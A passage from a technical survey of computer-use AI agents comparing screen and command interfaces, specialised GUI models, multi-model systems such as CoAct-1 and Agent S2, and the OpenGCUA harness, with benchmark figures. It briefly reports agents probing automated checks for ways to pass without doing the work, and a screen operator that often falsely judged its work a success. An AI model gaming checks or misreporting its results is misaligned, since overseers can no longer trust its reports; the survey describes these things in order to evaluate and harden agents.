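Agents did worse on spreadsheets with commands than by screen, which is odd because the top models did slightly better with code in Artificial Analysis' office tests. In those tests, the code could edit the files directly. Zhou and colleagues forbade this because they wanted to compare the interfaces, and an agent that rewrites the file with its own script bypasses the application. They say their results don't show how well unrestricted agents would do.

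In another test, Wei and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 use Bash and Python as well as the skills, on 343 tasks that suit commands. It completed 67.2%, compared with 73.0% on the screen, and took 141 seconds per task instead of 622. The gap in completion was about six points, compared with 24 in the experiment that banned free coding. The tasks were not identical, but the ban probably explains much of the difference between the two gaps.

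*Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reports how coding agents did on OSWorld-Verified, whose tasks were designed for the screen. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 54.0%, or 71.8% after an audit of the results. The same model scored 78.7% when it worked through the screen. In *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft let GPT-5.4 write code freely and read the accessibility tree. It scored 66.1% on the original OSWorld without screenshots or mouse control and 65.6% with them, a difference within the normal variation between runs.

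In everyday use, an agent may also switch between commands and clicks during a task, as the one in *OpenGCUA* (2026) does.

### Newer models

GPT-5.5 would probably have scored higher than GPT-5.4 on the screen as well. Its published score on OSWorld-Verified is 78.7%, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.4. If it had a similar advantage on the 440 tasks, the repaired commands' lead over the screen would be about six points instead of ten.

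Later models do better on the screen. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified and Claude Fable 5 scores 85.0%, according to a table from R&D World (2026). OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding elements on the screens of professional software, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better accuracy at finding elements should reduce failures caused by missing a control, though it won't help an agent that is looking in the wrong menu. Astra also takes about 40 minutes per task on *OSWorld 2.0*, while Sol takes about 75, so the speed advantage of commands may be shrinking.

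Newer models may improve just as much with commands. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the command score by 24 points, slightly more than repairing all the skills did.

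## Models trained only for interfaces: GUI-Owl-1.5 and its rivals

In the comparison of screens and commands, the specialised model EvoCUA-32B was much weaker on spreadsheets than on the web. Much of this gap comes from how such models are trained.

The line between specialised and general models depends partly on which abilities a model's makers emphasise. Xie and colleagues label EvoCUA a general model in their list of results, while Xu and colleagues group it with the GUI models. Many specialised models also began as general ones and were then trained further.

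### From a general model to an interface model

GUI-Owl-1.5, which Alibaba's Tongyi Lab released in February 2026, starts from Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's general model for text and images. It comes in sizes from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, and Xu and colleagues report scores for sizes up to 32 billion. The "thinking" versions write out their reasoning before each action, while the "instruct" versions skip that step and are faster.

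To learn grounding, the model needs screenshots with labelled elements. These are expensive for professional programs, because labellers have to know the program. The team therefore had AI models generate imitation screenshots of such programs and combined single windows into crowded desktops. It also paired requests with screens that lack the requested element, so that GUI-Owl would learn to answer that nothing matches. This worked for the 32B instruct version, which correctly refused 70.4% of such requests in one test, but the thinking version refused only 5.6%.

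The model also needs recordings of whole tasks. For each application, people drew a map of sub-tasks, with arrows showing which could follow which. In an email app, one path might be to find a message, open it and forward it. A program picked paths at random, and a language model turned each one into an instruction. An agent then attempted the task on a real device, with a check after every sub-task. If it failed partway, the team kept the recording up to the last confirmed sub-task. People demonstrated the tasks that the agent repeatedly failed.

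Real applications are hard to train on because they block automated visitors and don't report whether an action was right. The team therefore built web pages that imitate word processors, spreadsheets and popular apps, where a program can read the exact state and often carry out the correct steps itself. Without recordings from these pages in its training data, the 8B thinking model's score fell from 75.4% to 42.0% on the team's own desktop test, which covers dragging, scrolling and office documents, and from 86.7% to 50.0% on the team's test of Chinese phone apps. The drops are evidence that such a model's skills depend closely on which operations its training data covers.

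The recordings show which actions to take but not the reasons for them. For each step, a vision model described the screen, noted facts the agent would need later, and judged whether the action had worked. A language model then used these notes to write the reasoning for the step. Leaving this text out lowered the 8B model's score from 52.9% to 47.4% on OSWorld-Verified and from 71.6% to 65.0% on AndroidWorld.

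Training has three stages. In pre-training, the model reads software manuals and forum answers, and learns to predict how a screen will change after an action. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates recorded steps. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and learns from the results.

### Desktop, phone and browser in one model

As with the CAD model ComActor, reinforcement learning compares a group of attempts at the same task. If every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare. With *p* as the chance of success and *m* as the number of attempts, the chance of a mixed group is

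1 − *p*^*m* − (1 − *p*)^*m*

If a model completes a task 10% of the time, four attempts include both successes and failures only 34% of the time, but 16 attempts do so 81% of the time. Xu and colleagues therefore collect extra attempts and pick a small group from them. If the group contains only successes or only failures, they swap in one attempt with the opposite outcome. They describe this selection as nearly unbiased, which is true of a random pick but not after a swap. After a swap, a group of four has a success rate of at least 25%, even if the true rate is 10%. That bias is probably acceptable if it lets the model learn from hard tasks.

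A harder problem is that the platforms pull the model in different directions. The model has one set of weights for phones, desktops and browsers, although it learns which device it is using and has a separate list of actions for each. Training computes a gradient for each platform, which is the direction in which to change the weights to reduce errors there. Let *g_phone* and *g_desktop* be these gradients and η the size of a training step. After one step on phone tasks, the error on desktop tasks changes by about

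−η (*g_desktop* · *g_phone*)

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the desktop error rises. Mixing both kinds of task in a batch adds the gradients, so they partly cancel.

Xu and colleagues' solution is to train on one platform at a time and rotate. In their test on the 8B thinking model, scores fluctuated when they mixed platforms but stayed stable when they trained on phones for ten steps and then switched to desktops. Rotation stops the gradients from cancelling within a step, but by the formula above, a phone step can still harm desktop skills. The test also included only one switch, so it is weak evidence that many rounds of rotation would work.

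### GUI-Owl-1.5 beside UI-TARS-2 and Qwen3-VL

UI-TARS-2 is a specialised model that ByteDance released in September 2025 and trained with reinforcement learning over many turns of a task. The table compares it with GUI-Owl-1.5 and the general model Qwen3-VL, using figures from Xu and colleagues. WindowsAgentArena is a set of 154 tasks on Windows.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | WindowsAgentArena | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld |
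|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5 2B, instruct | 43.5% | 25.8% | 67.9% | 31.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 8B, instruct | 52.3% | 31.7% | 69.0% | 41.8% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 8B, thinking | 52.9% | 35.1% | 71.6% | 33.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 32B, instruct | 56.5% | 44.8% | 69.8% | 46.8% |
| UI-TARS-2 | 53.1% | 50.6% | 73.3% | – |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, instruct | 33.9% | 28.8% | 47.6% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, instruct | 32.6% | 30.9% | 57.3% | 9.0% |
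| Qwen3-VL 235B, instruct | 31.6% | 28.9% | 63.7% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, thinking | 38.1% | 32.1% | 62.0% | – |

Xu and colleagues write that the 8B thinking model beats UI-TARS-2 on OSWorld-Verified, but in their own figures it trails by 0.2 points, less than one task. They also write that it beats all general models on that benchmark, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 (62.9%), Kimi K2.5 (63.3%) and ByteDance's Seed-1.8 (61.9%) score higher in the same table. Their headline scores of 56.5% on the desktop and 71.6% on phones come from two different versions of GUI-Owl.

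The 32B version beats UI-TARS-2 by about 12 tasks on OSWorld-Verified, while UI-TARS-2 leads by about nine tasks on Windows. Neither gap is clearly larger than chance would produce, so the two models are roughly level. In the OSWorld team's own run, the 32B model scored 55.4% with a limit of 50 steps, against 53.1% for UI-TARS-2 with a limit of 100.

The comparison with Qwen3-VL is more informative, because GUI-Owl is the same model with more training on interfaces. At 32 billion parameters, the extra training raised the OSWorld-Verified score by 24 points and the MobileWorld score from 9.0% to 46.8%. Increasing the general instruct model from 8 billion to 235 billion parameters did not improve its desktop score. A 2B GUI-Owl beat every Qwen3-VL in the table on OSWorld-Verified and both phone benchmarks, but trailed all of them on Windows.

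GUI-Owl-1.5's accuracy varies with the software and the type of target. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the 32B instruct version found 80.2% of the text targets in CAD programs but only 48.4% of the icons. In creative software, it found 44.1% of the icons. Cropping to the likely region and looking again raised the icon scores to 65.6% in CAD programs and 67.1% in creative software. On WebArena, the best GUI-Owl model completed 48.4% of the tasks, while an agent built on the general model Gemini 3 Pro completed 71.6%.

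### Training on a model's own weaknesses

EvoCUA, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, learns largely from tasks that a program generates along with scripts to check the results. The model attempts these tasks on many virtual computers at once. The team then trains it to repeat what worked and to correct the steps where failed runs went wrong. The 32B version scored 56.7% on OSWorld-Verified.

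A company that uses one program all day might not need an agent that can operate everything. Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Learn from Weaknesses*, specialised small models in a single program at a time, with EvoCUA-8B as the student and EvoCUA-32B as the teacher. For each program, people wrote ten simple tasks in less than two hours, and the rest was automatic:

1. The teacher and the student both attempt every task. The method keeps the tasks that the teacher completes and the student fails, since these are certainly possible.
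2. GPT-5 mini summarises why the student failed and writes new tasks. Some target these weaknesses, and others explore parts of the program that earlier tasks missed. The cycle runs five times.
3. The method replays each successful teacher run and asks the student at every step what it would do. Wherever the two differ, the pair of actions becomes a training example.

Training uses direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. Let *s*(*a*) be the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to an action *a*, and *s₀*(*a*) the same quantity for the student before training. With *a⁺* as the teacher's action and *a⁻* as the student's, training reduces

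−log σ( β [ (*s*(*a⁺*) − *s*(*a⁻*)) − (*s₀*(*a⁺*) − *s₀*(*a⁻*)) ] )

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the student favours the teacher's action more than it originally did.

Kim and colleagues' main change is to count only part of each answer. If the student chose the wrong kind of action, such as typing instead of clicking, the probabilities cover the action and the sentence describing it. If it chose the right kind but got the details wrong, such as clicking more than 20 pixels off, they cover only the action. They never cover the student's written reasoning, so the student doesn't have to imitate the teacher's.

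The students improved on all eight programs. EvoCUA-8B's average on the original OSWorld tasks rose from 50.7% to 62.2%, almost level with its 32B teacher's 63.8%. OpenCUA-7B, a model from another team, rose from 37.7% to 48.7%. EvoCUA-8B beat its teacher on GIMP, Thunderbird and the code editor VS Code, but its lead on Thunderbird, 73.3% to 60.0%, is a difference of only two tasks out of 15.

Targeting a model's weaknesses matters more than the amount of training data. On four of the programs, the untrained student averaged 40.7%. Training on a large existing set of human-checked recordings raised that to 47.9%, while Kim and colleagues' method reached 55.2% with between 22 and 52 recordings per program. Ordinary preference training on the whole answer, using the same recordings, reached only 45.6%. In the spreadsheet program Calc, OpenCUA-7B scored 11.9% untrained and 19.2% after training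 on its own failures, but only 9.9% after training on EvoCUA's.

In principle, the student loses no ability outside the chosen program. Everything it learns goes into an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model, and switching the adapter off restores the original. But each specialist was tested only on the program it trained on, so the results don't show how the Calc adapter would behave in Writer. A job such as the expense claim would also need a way to change adapters as the agent moves between programs, which Kim and colleagues leave for future work.

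Training the same weights on one program after another, without separate adapters, is riskier. In *Continual GUI Agents*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that existing methods don't keep grounding stable as new programs and screen resolutions are added. *CGL* (2026) measures forgetting by the drop in accuracy on earlier tasks after a model has learned later ones. A developer who wants broad coverage must therefore collect data for more programs and also keep the model from forgetting what it learned earlier. Small models have less capacity to learn more programs without forgetting, which is a large part of why they have tended to stay narrow.

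### How the lead changed hands

In mid-2025 there was a good case for specialised models. *OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 416 everyday desktop tasks. UI-TARS-72B, an earlier ByteDance model, completed 11.4%, compared with 1.6% to 7.5% for the general models and 71.9% for people.

The specialist's lead came entirely from easy tasks. It completed 48.0% of the tasks that spelled out the steps and 14.0% of those that needed simple planning. On tasks with surprises, such as an unexpected window, it completed 1.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 2.7%, and it completed none of the complex workflows. Chen and colleagues also couldn't prompt it to follow the benchmark's list of permitted actions. A general model can usually adapt to new tools from a description, but a model trained on only one format may not.

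Size made little difference here either. In the OSWorld team's July 2025 results, UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 27.4%, compared with 23.0% for OpenAI's much larger general model o3 and 5.0% for the general Qwen2.5-VL-72B. But Claude Sonnet 4, another general model, already scored higher than all three. The table lists every later record among models that work from the screen alone, according to Yutori's copy of the official results.

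| Date of result | Model | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | General | 43.9% |
| 1 October 2025 | OpenCUA-72B | Specialised | 45.0% |
| 14 October 2025 | UI-TARS-2 | Specialised | 53.1% |
| 31 October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 62.9% |
| 31 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | General | 63.3% |
| 8 March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 72.1% |
| 20 April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | Specialised | 80.4% |
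| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | General | 80.7% |
| 1 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | General | 86.0% |

After general models took the lead from specialists, specialists regained it twice, for about a month in autumn 2025 and for almost three months in 2026. The second period partly reflects which models the OSWorld team had tested, since Anthropic itself reports 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, which was out by June.

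The ranking has since become crowded at the top. The next table adds results that companies measured themselves, including those Steel had collected by 11 October. It leaves out systems that combine several models. One such system had a score of 90.2% in August.

| Model | Kind | OSWorld-Verified | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | General | 86.1% | Its maker |
| Claude Fable 5 | General | 86.0% | OSWorld team |
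| Navigator n2 | Specialised | 85.3% | Its maker |
| Claude Opus 5 | General | 83.4% | OSWorld team |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | General | 80.7% | OSWorld team |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | Specialised | 80.4% | OSWorld team |
| MiniMax M3 | General | 75.2% | OSWorld team |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 32B | Specialised | 55.4% | OSWorld team |
| UI-TARS-2 | Specialised | 53.1% | OSWorld team |

The top three are effectively tied. In Anthropic's five runs, Fable 5 averaged 85.0%, a point below the official run, and Navigator n2 may type commands as well as use the screen. GUI-Owl-1.5 trails by about 30 points only half a year after its release, but the newest specialist models nearly match the best general models on these short tasks.

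### What specialisation still buys

The clearest advantage of models trained only for interfaces is price. Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026) has 27 billion parameters, and Yutori reports a partial score of 65.2% on *OSWorld 2.0* at $1.46 per task. In XLANG Lab's tests in June, GPT-5.5 scored 49.5% at $26 per task. MiniMax M3, a general model, cost about as little as n2 but scored only 22.3%. Different teams measured these costs, and Yutori sells n2, but GPT-5.5 cost nearly 18 times as much, so n2 would still be much cheaper even if the figures were quite inaccurate.

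A small model can also run on a company's own machines, which matters when the screen shows medical or financial records. Holo3-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion to produce each token, so it runs much faster than its size suggests. At half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 17.5 gigabytes. H Company's *Holo3.1* adds versions with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters, and compressed weights for local use.

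General models can absorb what the specialists learn when their makers also train them to use computers, and the large companies now report OSWorld scores at almost every launch. The Qwen3-VL results show that size alone is not enough. Specialists also depend on general models throughout their development. GUI-Owl-1.5 started from Qwen3-VL, and its makers used models such as Claude to describe how screens change. H Company's *Holo3 35B A3B* started from the general Qwen3.5. Each new general model is therefore a better starting point for the next specialist as well as a stronger competitor.

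General models have moved ahead again on longer tasks. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), n2's partial score of 65.2% is close to Claude Fable 5's 66.1%, but below Claude Opus 5's 70.6%, GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% and Claude Fable 5.1's 77.9%.

Specialised models are also becoming less narrow. Yutori's earlier Navigator models worked only in browsers. For n2, the company used agents to explore hundreds of applications and propose tasks, and then to look for ways of passing the automatic checks without doing the work. After each round of training, the company based the next tasks on the new model's failures. This produced more than 10,000 tasks in two months, including some in engineering and creative software. H Company offers its newer Holo4 as one model for screens, code and tools. Both companies still train primarily for computer use.

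A model specialized for a single program is harder to justify now. Kim and colleagues' training takes less than five hours on one graphics processor and raises EvoCUA-8B's score in Calc from 28.1% to 41.1%, but the general model Kimi K2.6 scores 80.9% on the same tasks without that training. The small model makes sense only where the larger one is too slow or too expensive, or where the spreadsheet can't be shared with it.

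## Splitting the work among several models: Agent S2, CoAct-1 and Surfer 2

In 2025, developers often couldn't find one model that both planned well and clicked accurately, so several teams combined two or more models and gave each the part of the job it did best.

### Good planners that missed the button

*CODA* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off: general models planned well but were imprecise on the screen, while specialised GUI models were precise but planned poorly. In one of its examples from scientific software, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model, had to set the date in the astronomy program Celestia. It correctly decided to open the Time menu but clicked the Navigation menu next to it. The specialised UI-TARS-1.5, which had to add labels and notes in another program, opened one menu after another without working out where the function was likely to be.

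Sun and colleagues paired a general model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with UI-TARS-1.5-7B. At each step the planner writes what to do next and names the target, and the executor turns this into a click at particular coordinates. The team trained only the planner, because the executor already handled clear plans well. The planner writes several plans for the same step, the executor turns each one into an action, and each plan earns

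*r* = *k* + *d*

Here *k* is 1 if the action is of the same kind as the one in a successful run (both are clicks, for instance) and 0 otherwise. The closeness *d*, between 0 and 1, measures how nearly the details of the two actions match, such as where they click. As with ComActor's scripts, training favours the better plans in each group, so the planner learns to write instructions that this executor carries out correctly.

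On four programs from ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific software, Qwen2.5-VL-32B averaged 7.6% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B averaged 5.1%. Combined as planner and executor, they reached 14.4% with a separately trained planner for each program, and 21.0% with one planner trained on successful runs from all four. The executor needed specialized training here, but the planner did better when trained on several programs together.

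Pairing a planner with a smaller model also helped on phones. Wang and colleagues list Gemini 2.5 Pro as completing 31.0% of AndroidWorld tasks alone and 60.3% when their 3-billion-parameter model carried out its instructions.

But a specialised model isn't always the better executor. On 39 OSWorld tasks, again with Gemini as the planner, the general Qwen2.5-VL-32B completed 17, Wang and colleagues' small model completed 15 and UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 11. Qwen2.5-VL-32B is much larger than the other two, which may explain its lead. An executor also has to follow another model's instructions, and training on whole tasks doesn't teach that.

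### Agent S2 strikes out a paragraph

*Agent S2* (Agashe, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Simular Research released in April 2025. A general model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet plans as the manager and chooses actions as the worker. Three specialists find places on the screen or fill in spreadsheet cells.

In one task, the user wants the last paragraph of a document struck through. The manager looks at the screen and lists sub-goals, which might be to select the paragraph, apply the strikethrough and save the file. The worker receives the first sub-goal, decides to select the text, and chooses a specialist to locate it.

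The picture specialist, UI-TARS-72B, takes a description such as "the Format menu" and returns a point to click. It is a poor choice for selecting text, because a point a few pixels off can miss the first letter. The text specialist is Tesseract, a program that recognises printed characters. The worker gives it the first and last words of a passage, and it returns the coordinates where the passage starts and ends. In one recorded run, the worker tried to select a paragraph with the picture specialist, then switched to the text specialist.

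The third specialist handles spreadsheets. To fill a new "Profit" column, the worker lists the cells and their contents, and a script writes them into the file through LibreOffice's programming interface. So Agent S2 already bypassed the screen for this kind of work, although the paper describes the script as a form of grounding.

Once the paragraph is selected, the worker reports success and the manager rewrites the remaining sub-goals using the original instruction, the old list and a new screenshot. This helps when the software doesn't match the plan. When asked to turn off "Dim screen when inactive", the agent found no setting with exactly that name, revised its plan and found the right one.

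With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Agent S2 completed 27.0% of OSWorld tasks within 15 steps and 34.5% within 50. Anthropic's own agent, using the same model, completed 15.5% and 26.0%. Agashe and colleagues report a relative improvement of 32.7% over Anthropic's agent at 50 steps. But OpenAI's computer-use agent completed 32.6% of tasks at 50 steps, so Agent S2 led the best single model by 1.9 percentage points, or about seven tasks.

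Agent S2 also completed 29.8% of the tasks in WindowsAgentArena, up from a previous best of 19.5%, and 54.3% of those in AndroidWorld, up from 46.6%. The team left out the manager on AndroidWorld because the tasks were short.

Agent S2's ablations, which remove or replace one part at a time, used 65 OSWorld tasks. With 50 steps, choosing among specialists raised the number completed from 22 to 25. Replanning after every sub-goal, instead of only after a failure, added four completed tasks. Either gain could be due to chance. The evidence for using a separate model for visual grounding, which means finding the right item in a screenshot, is a little stronger, because two models with 7 billion parameters did this better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once specialists handled grounding, bad plans became the most common cause of failure.

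### CoAct-1 adds a programmer

*CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026) lets its planner, called the orchestrator, choose between the screen and code. The orchestrator looks at a screenshot and assigns one sub-task at a time, but never operates the computer itself. Each sub-task goes either to a screen operator, which clicks and types, or to a programmer, which writes and runs Python or Bash scripts. The orchestrator was OpenAI's o3, the programmer was the smaller o4-mini, and the screen operator was OpenAI's computer-use model.

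When a sub-task ends, another call to o4-mini summarizes the programmer's work for the orchestrator. The screen operator writes its own description, and the orchestrator also gets the final screenshot. The system then clears the executor's memory so that earlier work doesn't interfere with the next sub-task.

CoAct-1 completed 60.8% of the tasks in OSWorld and 52.5% of those in WindowsAgentArena. Agent S2 completed 29.8% of the WindowsAgentArena tasks, but it was limited to 15 steps per task. With the same limit, CoAct-1 completed 21.4%.

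Song and colleagues also tested the system on OSWorld with only one of its two executors.

| Version of CoAct-1 | Office tasks | All tasks | Steps per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer only | 40.9% | 35.7% | 1.1 |
| Screen operator only | 43.5% | 50.7% | 11.2 |
| Both | 64.8% | 60.8% | 10.2 |

Adding the programmer raised the overall score by ten points, mostly through office tasks. The version with both executors completed 18 of the 24 operating-system tasks, one fewer than the screen operator alone.

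In CoAct-1, the orchestrator that plans the work seems to have mattered more than the code. OpenAI's computer-use model scored 31.4% on its own with 100 steps, and 50.7% as CoAct-1's screen operator without the programmer agent. Replacing o3 with o4-mini as the orchestrator cut the full system's score from 60.8% to 43.4%.

Song and colleagues also emphasise efficiency, comparing CoAct-1's 10.2 steps with 15.2 for GTA-1, an agent that only clicks and types. CoAct-1 needed only 11.2 steps without the programmer, so most of that saving doesn't come from code. The step counts cover interactions with the computer but leave out calls to the orchestrator and the summariser, so they understate how much work the models do.

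### Surfer 2 on web, desktop and phone

H Company released *Surfer 2*, a single design for browsers, desktops and phones, in October 2025. It works from screenshots alone, and the company did not train it for particular tasks.

The core of the system is the navigator. At each step it records useful information from the screen, reasons about what to do and chooses an action. If the action is a click, for example on "the blue submit button", a separate model from the company's Holo1.5 series finds the coordinates. When the navigator concludes that the task is finished, a validator reads the history and the latest screenshots, and either accepts the result or returns it to the navigator with comments. On complex tasks, an orchestrator divides the goal into sub-tasks and revises the plan if one fails. Browser sessions and open applications carry over from one sub-task to the next.

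| Benchmark | Orchestrator | Navigator | One attempt | Any of several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.1% | 100% (10 attempts) |
| WebArena | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.6% | 84.9% (10 attempts) |
| OSWorld | None | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.1% | 77.0% (10 attempts) |
| AndroidWorld | None | o3 | 87.1% | 93.1% (3 attempts) |

The last column counts a task as completed if any attempt succeeded. A user would get that result only by knowing which attempt to keep. H Company's claim to beat people on every benchmark depends on these figures, because the single-attempt score on OSWorld is well below the human testers' 72.4%.

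Surfer 2's "unified" design also varies between benchmarks. It used the orchestrator only on the web benchmarks, so its desktop and phone scores are not evidence for a separate planner. In the same month, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% without any helper models in the OSWorld team's own test. The two test set-ups may differ, but there is little sign that the validator and the separate clicking model improved on Sonnet 4.5 alone.

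H Company tested its choice of clicking model by replacing Holo1.5 with UI-TARS-7B, which lowered the score by 3.2 points on OSWorld and 5.2 points on AndroidWorld. Both versions used a specialist model for clicking, so the test doesn't show whether Sonnet 4.5 needed one.

H Company estimates that validation catches 15% to 20% of errors before they spread, but that the best clicking models still miss 5% to 8% of screen elements. The orchestrator alone can cost $1 to $5 on a complex task. The company has since moved towards a single model, Holo4.

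### What a hand-off loses

In CoAct-1, the orchestrator can judge progress only from the summaries and screenshots it receives. If the screen operator types a wrong value near the top of a spreadsheet and then scrolls down, the final screenshot doesn't show the error, so the orchestrator carries on. A similar problem arises when the programmer edits a file that is open in another program, because the window keeps showing the old contents. Song and colleagues had to instruct the orchestrator to have the file reopened before checking it, and never to let the screen operator check results, because the operator often wrongly judged that it had succeeded.

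In some runs, the orchestrator guessed what an unopened website would contain and sent the screen operator to work on things that weren't there.

Information also gets lost between a planner and a specialist that clicks. *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (2026) notes that a description in words can lose spatial and contextual detail. If a toolbar has two similar icons, the planner may choose one and still write a description that fits both.

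Splitting the work also forces the choice between screen and code too early. *OpenGCUA* points out that the orchestrator in such systems chooses an interface once per sub-task, and the executor then has to stay with it. *OS-Helix* (2026) describes a job that suits a single model better. The agent looked at course material in the browser, worked out the pattern in the addresses of the lecture files, and wrote a loop to download the rest. In CoAct-1, the screen operator would have had to mention that pattern in its closing report without knowing that a programmer might need it.

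### Which gains survive

Simular's next system, Agent S3, provides the most direct test of the manager. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) ran Agent S2 with GPT-5 on 361 OSWorld tasks, then removed the manager.

| System with GPT-5 | Tasks completed | Model calls per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 | 48.8% | 74 | 39 minutes |
| Agent S2 without the manager | 57.9% | 41 | 19 minutes |
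| Agent S3 | 62.6% | 35 | 15 minutes |

Without the manager, the agent completed about 33 more tasks and took half the time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues explain that newer models can keep a short plan in memory and change it at any point, while a separate manager's sub-goals go out of date. Agashe and colleagues had earlier compared two ways of replanning, so they couldn't tell whether the agent would do better without a manager.

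Agent S3 still has a coding helper, but the agent that operates the screen decides when to call it. Even with this simpler arrangement, in some runs the screen agent didn't recognise what the helper had changed and overwrote it.

The pattern continued with newer models. *CUAWright* (2026), which describes an agent that works from a terminal, found that a single agent performed as well as a team that included a planner. The team needed a median of 151 turns instead of 101 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 137 instead of 73 with GPT-5.5. The planner often wrote inaccurate criteria for success, which the other agent then used to check its work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) similarly found, across 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, that coordination helps less once a single agent is already good and adds overhead on tasks with many tools.

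The original reason for using a separate clicking model has weakened the most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed help finding buttons, but five general models lost no points to faulty clicking in the December 2026 office test. Small models can still save time or money on simple steps, as in the phone agent Coati, but Sun and colleagues made a different argument.

Some recent results do favour dividing the work. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) gave ByteDance's Seed-1.8 a GPT-5.4 planner and compared it with Seed-1.8 alone on all 369 OSWorld tasks. The planner helped most where a sub-task can be described in one line of text, such as entering a given formula in a given cell. It helped less in Writer (4.4 points) and on tasks with several applications (8.9 points), where steps more often depend on what earlier screens showed. But GPT-5.4 is a strong computer-use model, so part of the gain probably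 comes from adding a better model rather than from dividing the work.

*StateAct* (2026) found a clearer benefit on the long tasks of *OSWorld 2.0*. Its main agent reads and changes files and program data directly, and hands any screen work to a subagent. This arrangement earned a partial score of 61.6%, compared with 51.3% when the main agent operated the screen itself. That change also led the main agent to work less with program data, so the ten-point difference isn't all due to delegation. Letting subagents delegate further made the results worse.

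Ma and colleagues improved results on *OSWorld 2.0* by using three copies of the same model, so the gains reflect better record-keeping and checking rather than a combination of different models' abilities. The team of agents in *CUAWright* may have added nothing because the single agent could already keep notes in files.

Several models can also work on the same task separately. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran Agent S3 ten times on each task, had a model summarise what each run changed, and had another model pick the best run. With GPT-5, this raised the score from 62.6% to 69.9%. Five runs with GPT-5 and five with Claude Opus 4.5 reached 72.6%, partly because the two models succeed on different tasks. Ten runs cost more than $7 per task, compared with $0.72 for one. Each run also needs a separate copy of the computer. The method can't be used when the attempts have real effects, such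 as submitting an expense claim.

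## One general model that chooses its own interface: OpenGCUA

CoAct-1's planner chose between the screen and code once per sub-task, then waited for a summary. A single model that can use both needs no handover and can switch in the middle of a sub-task. Alibaba's MAI-UI Team, which also trained Qwen-UI-Agent, built a harness on this idea and described it in *OpenGCUA* (short for "open generalist computer-use agent") in October 2026. The team ran eight existing models in the harness and measured what changed. The release contains no new model.

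### Three decisions at every step

With this design, the model decides at each step what to observe, how to act and what to keep. It can request a screenshot, an accessibility tree, both or neither, and it always receives whatever its last program printed. It can click, act on an element in the accessibility tree, run command-line commands, call an outside service, or write a program that combines these. It also keeps its own plan and record of progress.

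The basic formula for an agent, which draws an action from the latest observation, has no place for memory. The MAI-UI Team's formula does:

( *q_t*, *p_t*, *m_next* ) ~ π( · | *m_t*, *o_t* )

Here *m_t* is the agent's working memory, which starts with the instruction, and *o_t* is the observation from the previous step. The policy π uses these to produce a list of requested views (*q_t*, which may be empty), a program to run (*p_t*) and an updated memory (*m_next*). The computer runs the program, and the next observation consists of the program's output and the requested views.

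Older designs fit the same formula, but their developers fixed some of the choices in advance.

| Agent | What it observes | How it acts | Who decides what it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | A screenshot after every step | One click or key action | The harness, by a rule such as keeping the last few screenshots |
| Commands only | Printed output, never the screen | Shell commands and scripts | Partly the model |
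| Several models, as in CoAct-1 | Whatever each model's role allows | Screen or code, fixed for each sub-task | The planner and its helpers |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | A screenshot after every step, plus command output | A list of clicks and commands, written in advance | The harness |
| OpenGCUA | The model's choice | A program that can use every interface | The model |

The harness the team tested falls short of the last row of the table. On OSWorld 2.0, the model could request a screenshot but not an accessibility tree, and the harness still removed old screenshots and command output by fixed rules. The model controlled its memory mostly by updating a to-do list.

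### Filling sixty rows

Suppose an agent has to enter 60 customers from a file into a web form with three fields. Each customer takes six actions: type, Tab, type, Tab, type, Enter. An agent that issues one action per step needs 360 of the 500 steps that OSWorld 2.0 allows.

A model that can send a list of actions could send all 360 at once, but it must first read all 60 rows, copy them without a mistake, and write the last action before the first has run. If row 12 brings up a warning about a duplicate customer, the remaining keystrokes go into the warning box.

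A program avoids both problems. In outline, with invented function names:

```
rows = read_file("customers.csv")
for name, city, phone in rows:
    fill_form(name, city, phone)
    if warning_is_open():
        print("Stopped at", name)
        break
print(count_saved(), "saved out of", len(rows))
```

The model copies no phone numbers and doesn't need the row count. The program stops at the warning, so the model's next step only has to deal with row 12.

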